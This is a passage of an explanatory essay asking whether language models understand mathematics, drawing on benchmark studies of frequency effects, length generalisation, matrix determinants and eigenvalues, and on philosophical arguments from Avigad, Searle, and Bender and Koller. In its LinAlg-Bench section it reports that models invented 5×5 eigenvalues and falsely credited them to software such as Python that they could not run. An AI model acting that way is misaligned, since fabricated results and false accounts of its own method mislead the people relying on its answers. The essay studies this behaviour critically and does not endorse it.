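With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the rarest. The gap grew to 90 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked the problems by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, which looks a lot like recall. For addition, where the model scored 88%, the gap was 17 points.

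Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with frequency. Razeghi and colleagues said they were making no causal claim. But size can't explain why the model did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23. However, after 16 examples, the model converted decades to years perfectly, with no gap between common and rare numbers. That task only requires adding a zero to the end, and the model seems to have learned the rule.

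McCoy and colleagues controlled the difficulty more tightly by pairing common tasks with rare ones that need the same operations. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples are common on the internet, whereas multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no particular use. For the input 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the first formula, but 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the second. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 on this and some other pairs.

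| Common version | GPT-4 | Other version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Decode a text with letters shifted by 3 | 76% | Letters shifted by 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards | 82% | Sort numbers downwards (about as common) | 80% |

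The last row is a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions the two ways of sorting numbers about equally often, and the gap nearly disappears for numbers. The cipher result is the strongest evidence against any claim that GPT-4 had learned a general procedure, because someone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can also shift them by 2. The Fahrenheit gap also remained (44% against 0%) in a second test where both formulas had the same correct outputs.

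GPT-4 had to answer these questions without a chain of thought, which matters a great deal. A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of every task, including the two formulas. The researchers then made two of the tasks harder so that the model would make more errors. When all the words to be sorted began with *i*, o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse order. It was also better at undoing a shift of 13, the usual one in online forums, than a shift of 12, unless the decoded sentence was very likely. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

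Token counts followed a similar pattern. For acronyms, o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters but wrote a much longer chain of thought for second letters. For the two formulas, the only mathematical pair, the lengths were nearly identical, so no sign of the frequency effect remained. A longer chain of thought is also weak evidence of pattern matching, because people take longer to sort words in reverse alphabetical order even though they understand the task.

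### The same procedure on larger problems

A solver that has learned the procedure for long multiplication should be able to multiply numbers larger than those it learned from, with occasional slips, while one that has only stored pieces of solved examples should fail on problems those pieces don't cover.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested this on multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, but only 4% of four-digit ones (a figure cited in *Beyond Accuracy* by Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Dziri and colleagues then trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of limited size. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on the worked steps did not help, and neither did spending $50,000 on further training long after its accuracy had levelled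 off.

To find out why, they drew each calculation as a graph. For 7 × 49, one point of the graph is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Another is 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carry gives 34, so the answer is 343. All the steps that lead to a value form its subgraph. The researchers found that the subgraphs behind correct answers had occurred in the training data far more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that models match familiar chains of steps instead of applying the procedure. This is the subtler kind of pattern matching, since the question as a whole can be new.

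This evidence is a correlation, but another of their findings supports the same conclusion. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. A solver that relied on its working would rarely reach a correct answer after making an error. Models also learned regularities that give part of an answer without the full calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (17 × 24 ends in 8 because 7 × 4 = 28), and the first digit of the product can often be guessed from their first digits.

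Dziri and colleagues added a theoretical argument about compounding errors. If a solver gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. However, the formula also applies to a person who fully understands multiplication but sometimes makes mistakes. It also doesn't account for checking, and reasoning models often go back and correct themselves.

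In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested early reasoning models. They distrusted competition problems because models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while people had done better, which suggested contamination. They instead used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

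The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to zero beyond a certain problem size, though that size was larger than for comparable models without a chain of thought. Near that size, the reasoning models' chains of thought became shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

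Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, and pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted every failure to solve these cases against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Those results have to be excluded, which leaves the smaller crossings and the other three puzzles.

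Lawsen's other objection was that some answers were too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 or more disks exceeds their limit of 64,000 tokens. But most of the models had failed before nine disks, where the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows that they could express the solution, but not that they understood it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. A better test would start from a scrambled arrangement of disks, which the textbook program doesn't handle.

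### Determinants and eigenvalues

*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) is the most detailed test of how matrix size affects models' performance in linear algebra. It tested ten models on matrices with three, four and five rows, with all tools switched off. The hardest tasks were determinants and eigenvalues.

The determinant of a square matrix is a number that is zero exactly when the rows are linearly dependent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it is *ad* − *bc*. For a larger matrix, you can multiply each entry of the first row by the determinant of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then add the results with alternating signs. This method, cofactor expansion, turns a 5×5 determinant into sixty 2×2 determinants. The eigenvalues of a matrix *A* are the numbers λ for which det(*A* − λ*I*) = 0, where *I* has ones on the diagonal and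 zeros elsewhere. Finding them for a 5×5 matrix means doing the same expansion with an unknown in it and solving an equation of degree five.

| Model | Det. 3×3 | Det. 4×4 | Det. 5×5 | Eig. 3×3 | Eig. 4×4 | Eig. 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 96% | 98% | 90% | 80% | 23% | 0% |
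| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 94% | 74% | 97% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 87% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 100% | 94% | 36% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 78% | 12% | 70% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 86% | 4% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92% | 26% | 0% | 63% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 22% | 0% | 43% | 17% | 0% |

The types of error also changed with matrix size. The most common error with 3×3 matrices was a wrong sign, while 47% of failures with 5×5 matrices were fabrications. In 205 answers about 5×5 eigenvalues, the model set up the right equation, remarked on how complex it was, and then made up values, typically attributing them to software it could not use, such as Python.

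Agarwal and colleagues attribute the collapse to limited working memory, since the models could describe a method that they failed to carry out. But in their tests, GPT-5.2 solved only 14 of 30 determinants of 5×5 matrices written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting code for mathematics, and 26 or 27 when the same kind of matrix appeared as a plain table or list. A memory limit alone should not make accuracy depend so much on notation. The conditions were also harsh. Most models had 8,192 tokens per answer and were instructed always to give a final answer, which left little room to say that they had not finished.

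### Slips and missing concepts

A model that matches patterns would score lower on larger matrices, but so would one that understands determinants and occasionally makes careless mistakes. Few mathematicians would trust themselves to compute a 5×5 determinant by hand without a slip, and nobody would conclude from a wrong sign that they did not know what a determinant is.

The scores allow a rough check of whether the models' errors are ordinary slips. Cofactor expansion takes 63 additions, subtractions and multiplications for a 4×4 matrix and 324 for a 5×5 one. If a model made errors at a constant rate per operation, its 5×5 accuracy should be its 4×4 accuracy raised to the power 324/63, or about 5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94% on 4×4 determinants, which predicts 73% on 5×5 ones, and it scored 74%. Llama 3.3 scored 86% on 4×4 determinants, which predicts 46% on 5×5 ones, but it scored 4%. DeepSeek's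 errors look like ordinary slips, but Llama's need a further explanation. Llama may have abandoned the calculation, made more slips per step because the numbers were longer, or seen few worked 5×5 examples.

That last possibility is a general problem with tests that vary size, because large worked examples are also rare. McCoy and colleagues' pairs are better evidence for pattern matching, since the rare formula isn't longer than the common one.

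The weaker models still did poorly with a different method. Agarwal and colleagues told five of them to use Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one row from another until every entry below the diagonal is zero. This method takes far fewer operations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 1 of 19 problems with it. Most of the errors began at the third or fourth step, when fractions appeared. Again, the models seem to have struggled with arithmetic rather than with the idea of a determinant.

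Patil and colleagues tried to separate the causes of failure by making algebra problems harder in one respect at a time. The seven models they tested, none of them reasoning models, could all add up 12 small products such as 3 × 2, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30 products. The researchers attribute this to a fixed limit of the architecture, because the smallest model and one about thirty times its size failed at the same point. But a shared cap on answer length would produce the same abrupt drop. They also tested sums such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 with up to 300 terms. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms on, while Claude 3.5 Haiku got every length right because it replaced the repeated addition with a multiplication. It used the meaning of multiplication to avoid the long procedure, much as a person would.

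A calculation slip tends to vary from one attempt to the next, and the solver can usually find it by checking. A missing concept produces errors even in small cases, or a method that does not fit the problem. One way to tell them apart is to set large problems that need little calculation. A 5×5 matrix with two equal rows has determinant 0. If all the entries below the diagonal are zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so a diagonal of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5 gives 120. A model that fails on ordinary 5×5 matrices but gets these right without expanding them has shown that it can use the concept, although it could also have memorised the two rules. A harder version could make one row the sum of two others, which also gives a determinant of 0.

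Tools remove most of the slips. With Python, a model can compute a 5×5 determinant in one line, and Agarwal and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of what models can do in practice. Errors that disappear when a model can run code were errors of execution, and they are weak evidence about its grasp of determinants. The correct answers are weak evidence too, because the software did the mathematics. When tools are available, a better test is a problem that doesn't mention determinants, such as whether three given planes meet in a single point, because the model has to work out for itself that a determinant would answer the question.

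## The case for understanding

Arguing that a language model understands determinants, and does not just calculate some of them correctly, requires first saying what understanding is. According to the ability account, understanding a piece of mathematics means having a set of abilities to reason with it. A student, a mathematician or a machine could have such abilities.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

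Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, sets out a recent version of this account in his essay *Mathematical Understanding* (2026). One of its starting points is that mathematicians often re-prove theorems in new ways, although one proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true, so they must be getting something else from the later proofs.

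One of Avigad's examples concerns sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². This always works, because of an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

The check doesn't show where the identity comes from. A second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. A reader who understands this proof can extend it by replacing *i* with √−2. The norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², which suggests that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

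On the ability account, being able to take that further step is part of understanding the theorem. Avigad describes knowledge as the definitions, theorems and proofs that someone has available, and understanding as what lets them use that knowledge and discover more.

In 2006 Avigad described understanding in terms of methods, fallible procedures that one could write down almost like a computer program. This turned out to be too detailed. What matters is that someone can recognise a statement about whole numbers as a special case of a theorem in algebra, whatever procedure they use. From 2008 Avigad therefore wrote about abilities instead. *The Mark of Understanding* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2021) separately defends an ability account after criticising several rival proposals.

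Avigad leaves it to cognitive science and computer science to explain how a brain, an algorithm or a neural network implements the abilities. Some abilities depend on others. Adding long numbers, for example, requires adding single digits and keeping track of place value. Avigad wants a theory to describe these dependencies as well as list what a system gets right, so that it explains why someone succeeds or fails.

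### Testing for the group concept

Avigad applies the account to groups, which are central to modern algebra. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, so that (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*). The set must contain an identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The integers form a group under addition, with identity 0, but not under multiplication, because no integer times 2 equals 1.

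According to Avigad, people who say that someone understands the group concept usually mean that the person can state the definition, recognise groups and come up with examples, distinguish between types of group, and apply theorems about them. One such theorem is Lagrange's: if a finite group contains a smaller group, the size of the smaller one divides the size of the larger one. A tester could turn the list into questions like these:

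| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| State the definition | What is a group? | The conditions above |
| Recognise groups | Do 1, 2 and 3 form a group if you multiply them and keep the remainder after dividing by 4? | No, since 2 × 2 gives 0, which is not in the set |
| Produce an example | Name a group in which the order of combination matters | The rearrangements of three objects |
| Distinguish types | Do 1, 2, 3, 4 (remainders after dividing by 5) and 1, 3, 5, 7 (after dividing by 8) have the same structure under multiplication? | No. In the second group, every element times itself gives 1, but in the first, 2 × 2 = 4 |
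| Apply a theorem | Can a group of 10 elements contain a group of 4? | No, since 4 does not divide 10 |
| Respect its limits | Must a group of 12 elements contain a group of 6? | No. The rotations of a regular tetrahedron do not |
| Spot a hidden group | What remainder does 2¹⁰⁰ leave after division by 101? | 1 |

The last question does not mention groups. But 101 is prime, so the numbers from 1 to 100 form a group under multiplication if you keep remainders after dividing by 101. Lagrange's theorem implies that raising any element of a 100-element group to the 100th power gives the identity. This kind of recognition led Avigad to prefer abilities to methods. All seven questions have textbook answers, so a real test would need new examples.

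By this standard, the ChatGPT of 2023 only partly understood the concept of a basis, since it could define one but accepted four polynomials as a basis of a five-dimensional space.

### What mathematicians credit AI with

In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Avigad wrote that AI now had abilities in which mathematicians had taken pride, such as solving very hard problems and constructing long, precise arguments. Avigad added that AI was moving towards finding analogies and formulating broad generalisations. Part of the evidence came from the First Proof challenge, in which Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems. Avigad expected AI to become better than people at proving theorems soon.

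Combined with the ability account, this implies that some AI systems understand some mathematics, at least to a degree. Avigad does not draw that conclusion in either essay. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) calls AI "nothing more than technology" and cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim.

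Other mathematicians have been similarly careful. The organisers of a workshop in Leiden wrote in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI had progressed from calculation to "sophisticated mathematical deduction". They meant symbolic programs as well as language models, and a program can carry out deductions without anyone thinking it understands them.

The argument from ability to understanding needs two premises. One is the ability account, which some philosophers reject because they think understanding takes more than ability. The other is that models have the abilities and have not just stored the answers to likely questions.

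### Too many sums to memorise

Memorization can't explain every correct answer a language model gives. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ whole numbers with 20 digits, which form about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs. A large model's training text contains roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens. Even if every token were a complete solved addition, the text would cover fewer than one pair in 10²⁵, so a model that reliably adds randomly chosen 20-digit numbers cannot be recalling memorized answers.

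The argument works only if there are far more possible questions than the training text could contain. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the training text could in principle include all their products. GPT-4's 59% accuracy on three-digit multiplication therefore does not rule out recall in the same way.

Even for 20-digit numbers, the argument rules out only memorisation. Someone who adds in columns needs to know 200 small facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and then repeats the same step in every column. This procedure works for all 8 × 10³⁹ pairs, and a solver can follow it by template matching. In base 8, however, a carry stands for eight instead of ten, so the usual steps give 27 + 15 = 42 when the correct answer is 44. A solver who knows what a carry means can adjust the procedure.

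### Training on problems with no overlap

Nobody can be sure what the training text of a commercial model contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program. Their main model was a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters.

Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, with the sentences in random order. In one example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers, and further quantities depend on it. The task is to find how many backpacks Central High has in total. To keep the arithmetic easy, the researchers used only remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The hard part is working out which quantities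 matter and in what order to calculate them.

Stripping the names and numbers from a solution leaves its template, which records the kinds of quantity involved and how each depends on earlier ones. The harder set of problems has at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for a model of this size to store. Ye and colleagues also used a fixed rule to divide the templates into two groups, then trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on problems from the other, so no test problem shared a template with any training problem.

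The model solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. The model had trained on solutions of up to 21 operations but could also solve problems that needed between 28 and 32. Its accuracy fell to around 80% on the hardest of these. Its correct solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation, even though the problems mentioned irrelevant quantities. Tests of the network's internal state suggested that it had identified the necessary quantities before it wrote the first step.

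This is strong evidence against memorised solutions and memorised templates for whole solutions. It also contrasts with the experiment by Dziri and colleagues, in which GPT-3 learned multiplication but failed on larger numbers. Using remainders may explain part of the difference, because it kept each calculation small however long the problem was.

But one procedure solves every problem in the collection: find out what the answer depends on, then calculate those quantities in a workable order. The program never generated a problem that the procedure can't solve, such as one that leaves out a necessary number or defines two quantities in terms of each other. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn a general procedure from examples, but not that the model would detect when the procedure fails. Ye and colleagues declined to extend their findings to models such as GPT-4.

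### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that had trained on ordinary text. They wanted to know which training documents had made the models' answers more probable, and whether those documents contained the answers.

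The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer, and *L*(*x*) is the model's error on the document. The symbol ∇ measures how each of these changes when the parameters change slightly. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the error on all the training data curves as the parameters change. A large positive result means training on the document made the answer more probable.

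The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines, and linear equations. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample contained documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 short calculations, but these documents were not among the most influential.

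A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents with the most influence on the larger model included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this shared influence, so similar wording does not explain it. The layout of the steps seemed to explain part of it.

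Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were combining procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledged that they might have missed the most influential documents, because they searched only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data. They thought this unlikely, given how relevant the documents they found were. They also chose simple tasks on which the models scored at least 80%, so their result may not apply to harder mathematics.

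A procedure from a document can still be a template. The formula for the slope of a line through two points is (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), which divides by zero when the line is vertical. One of the influential documents was code that checks for a vertical line before dividing. The study did not test whether the models had learned both the formula and the check.

In a later experiment, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models either on problems with worked solutions or on the theorems behind them (*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*). For each theorem, the training text included the conditions under which it holds, counterexamples, and an explanation of which object each symbol refers to. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 test problems from MATH.

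| Model | Before | After worked problems | After theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Peng and colleagues also found clear cases of template matching. When a question contained the words "right angle", models were more likely to apply Pythagoras's theorem, even if the angle in question was not 90°. Models benefited from being taught conditions explicitly, which suggests that what a model learns depends partly on how its training text presents the mathematics. However, the table gives only scores on final answers, which do not show that the models had begun to check conditions. On another benchmark, the smallest model did better after worked problems (45.4%) than after explicit teaching of conditions (42.4%).

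### Plato's square

Researchers have also looked for signs of reasoning in a single long conversation. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy to double the area of a square. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which makes the area four times as large. Socrates eventually leads him to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. If the old square has side 1, its diagonal is √2, so the new square has area 2.

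Mathematics education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT-4 the problem in a 2025 study. According to the University of Cambridge, they expected the chatbot to reproduce Socrates' famous solution. ChatGPT used algebra instead and kept to it when they complained that its answer was only approximate. It produced the geometrical solution only after they said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet it could describe Plato's text in detail when they asked about it.

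They then asked it to double the area of a rectangle without changing its proportions. ChatGPT again used algebra. When pressed, it replied that no geometrical solution was available because the rectangle's diagonal does not work. It was right about the diagonal, but a geometrical solution does exist. Each side has to grow by a factor of √2, so you can draw one square on the rectangle's length and another on its width, and use the diagonals of these squares as the new sides. With a triangle, ChatGPT again started with algebra but found a correct geometrical solution after further prompting.

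Stylianides argued that a system working only from memory would almost certainly have given the classical solution straight away. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was not reciting Plato, but weaker evidence that it was reasoning, because finding the side of a square from its area is a standard algebra exercise and ChatGPT may have followed that template. Marco thought it very unlikely that the false claim about the rectangle came from ChatGPT's training data. But template matching can also produce new mistakes, and ChatGPT may have carried over the diagonal from the square and given up when that method failed. Marco called ChatGPT's behaviour "learner-like", but both researchers stressed that language models do not think like people and warned against reading too much into the results.

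### Uneven abilities

GPT-4 could decode text whose letters had been shifted by three places, but hardly ever text shifted by two. Someone might object that such patchy abilities do not amount to understanding.

Understanding comes in degrees. Avigad points out that something either is a group or is not, but one person can understand groups better than another. People's abilities are also uneven. Most of the New Zealand students misjudged a subspace, but it would be strange to conclude that they understood no linear algebra. A model may likewise understand one topic well and another badly, and a single verdict on whether it "understands mathematics" would hide the difference.

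This answer is less convincing when the gap lies within what seems to be a single ability. GPT-4's failures with a shift of two mean that it lacked the general ability to shift letters, at least without a chain of thought. Its ability was much narrower, and a tester who tried only shifts of three would have overestimated it. Avigad writes that understanding elementary mathematics involves solving problems "across a range of variations", so a tester has to vary the problem before crediting a model with the ability.

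Such gaps mostly disappeared in the reasoning model o1-preview, at least until the tasks became harder, so the objection is weaker against it than against the chatbots of 2023.

Avigad does not specify how many of the abilities a system needs or how reliably it must use them. He accepts this vagueness because everyday talk about understanding is just as vague. A lecturer who says that a first-year student understands groups may mean much less than when saying the same of a colleague.

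## Does understanding need more than ability?

Some philosophers would reject the ability account even if a model had every ability on Avigad's list. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could pass any test of understanding and still understand nothing. Mathematicians sometimes check every step of a proof and still feel that they haven't understood it, so they want more from a proof than correctness.

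### The Chinese Room

Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with books of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and sends back other characters, which Chinese readers take for sensible answers. The person does not understand the questions. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so in Searle's view it doesn't understand the questions either, however good its answers are.

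The best-known reply is that the person is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work in their head. The person would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Critics object that this relies on intuition about a case nobody can picture. For example, a language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so someone who did one a second without a break would take over 400 years to produce a single token.

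Searle's thought experiment is convincing for simple mathematics. A person with rules for long multiplication in an unfamiliar notation could produce correct products without knowing that the symbols were numbers. On the ability account, too, this person doesn't understand multiplication, because they can only follow one procedure. The two views disagree about a person whose rule book lets them find counterexamples, spot hidden groups and prove new theorems. No exam can settle that disagreement, because Searle assumes the person's answers are perfect. For the same reason, his argument doesn't predict that a model will fail at any task, including writing a correct proof.

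### Form and meaning

A related argument does predict failures. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects the marks to something outside language. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers can use them to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker is using it to communicate. Bender and Koller argue that a system that has seen only expressions cannot learn this relation, because it has no examples of what the expressions are used to communicate.

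In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it cannot build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

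People, like language models, have never seen or touched a number. Bender and Koller accept that people can talk about abstract worlds as well as physical ones, and their argument requires only that the learner have some access to the subject besides text. People have such access to small numbers through counting, but much of their access to complex numbers or groups comes through more text and calculation.

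Suppose the octopus overhears only these facts about three symbols:

▲▲ = ▲  ▲● = ●▲ = ●  ▲■ = ■▲ = ■
●● = ■  ●■ = ■● = ▲  ■■ = ●

The octopus could work out that ▲ leaves everything unchanged, that every symbol has an inverse, and that the three form a group. It could not tell whether ● stands for 1 and ■ for 2 (adding and keeping the remainder after division by 3) or the other way round, because swapping them leaves every line true. It also could not tell whether the symbols stand for remainders or for rotations of a triangle. But mathematicians usually ignore these differences too, and treat groups with the same table as the same group. Avigad mentions a similar case, in which −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and a calculation stays valid if you exchange them throughout. Nobody can tell *i* from −*i* by arithmetic, whereas a coconut differs from a mango in ways the octopus can't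 discover.

The argument is therefore much weaker for pure mathematics than for talk about coconuts. It is stronger when mathematics is applied to the world, for instance in judging whether a bowl holds 7 apples.

Bender and Koller's argument also assumes that a language model is trained only to predict strings, which is no longer true of current systems. In a second thought experiment, they imagine training a model on Java programs without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Mathematical text already differs from such training data, because "17 × 24 = 408" contains both a calculation and its result. Reasoning models also receive rewards for correct answers, and some run code and read the output. These rewards and outputs count as information about meaning by the standard Bender and Koller set for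 Java. The successes of 2026 therefore don't refute their argument, which was about a different kind of system.

### Meaning as inferential role

The example of the three symbols assumes that rules for combining symbols can give them meaning. The philosopher Robert Brandom's theory of inferentialism supports this assumption. It holds that the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning, including what entitles someone to assert it and what follows from it. For example, you may assert that *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. It then follows that *n* + 1 is odd and that 4 divides *n*². On this view, someone who draws such inferences and rejects invalid ones understands "even" and doesn't also need contact with an object called evenness.

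This view, like the ability account, allows tests to reveal whether a model grasps a mathematical term. But inferentialists disagree about how much a term's role in reasoning includes. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), the strong version of the theory includes the situations in which people use a sentence, and models that handle more than text could fit this version. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers theories of this kind more suitable for language models than theories that connect words directly to the world. But it adds that loosening that connection does not by itself explain how a model's words get their meaning.

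*Why machines do not understand* (2023) rejects the inferential reply. It argues that people's inferences connect words as they do because people use the words to talk about reality. A model trained on the resulting text picks up these connections, but only a human reader can recover what the words mean.

This is a plausible account of where the inferences came from, since children learn "three" by counting things. But it doesn't show that a system that has mastered the inferences lacks something it needs for mathematics. A student can learn about 20-dimensional spaces entirely from books, without experiencing one. However, that student has also drawn shapes and measured rooms, and may understand 20 dimensions by extending what they know of three. Whether a model needs such a starting point remains open.

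### Why the steps come in this order

Mathematicians mostly worry about understanding proofs rather than words. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking each step. He answered that for most people it does not. They also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, illustrate the difference with a famous one-sentence proof by the mathematician Don Zagier. It establishes that every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 after division by 4 is a sum of two squares. The proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers with

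*x*² + 4*yz* = *p*

For *p* = 13 the three triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs off the triples and leaves exactly one over, so their number is odd. Here it pairs the second with the third. Exchanging *y* and *z* pairs the triples in another way. Since their number is odd, this must also leave at least one over, and that triple must have *y* = *z*. For 13 it is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

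The first rule has three cases, one of which turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*x* + 2*z*, *z*, *y* − *x* − *z*). Anyone who knows school algebra can check that the rule works, but the reason for trying it is far from obvious. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a system that only tracked whether each step followed could not pick out the crucial step, explain the choice of triples or summarise the strategy. They are criticising one theory of understanding, and explicitly do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

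A model could meet Poincaré's standard. Asking it to explain Zagier's proof would be a poor test, because mathematicians have discussed the proof online for years. It would be better to ask why the argument fails for 21, which also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 but is not a sum of two squares. The first rule leaves a triple unpaired only when *x* = *y*, and the equation then becomes *x*(*x* + 4*z*) = *p*. If *p* is prime, *x* has to be 1, so there is one such triple. For 21 there are two, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). The number of triples is then even, so the second pairing may leave none unpaired. A solver who finds this knows what the first rule is for and where the proof uses the fact that *p* is prime. With an unpublished proof, a tester could ask which steps can be reordered and what fails if one is removed.

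### Reconstructing the plan

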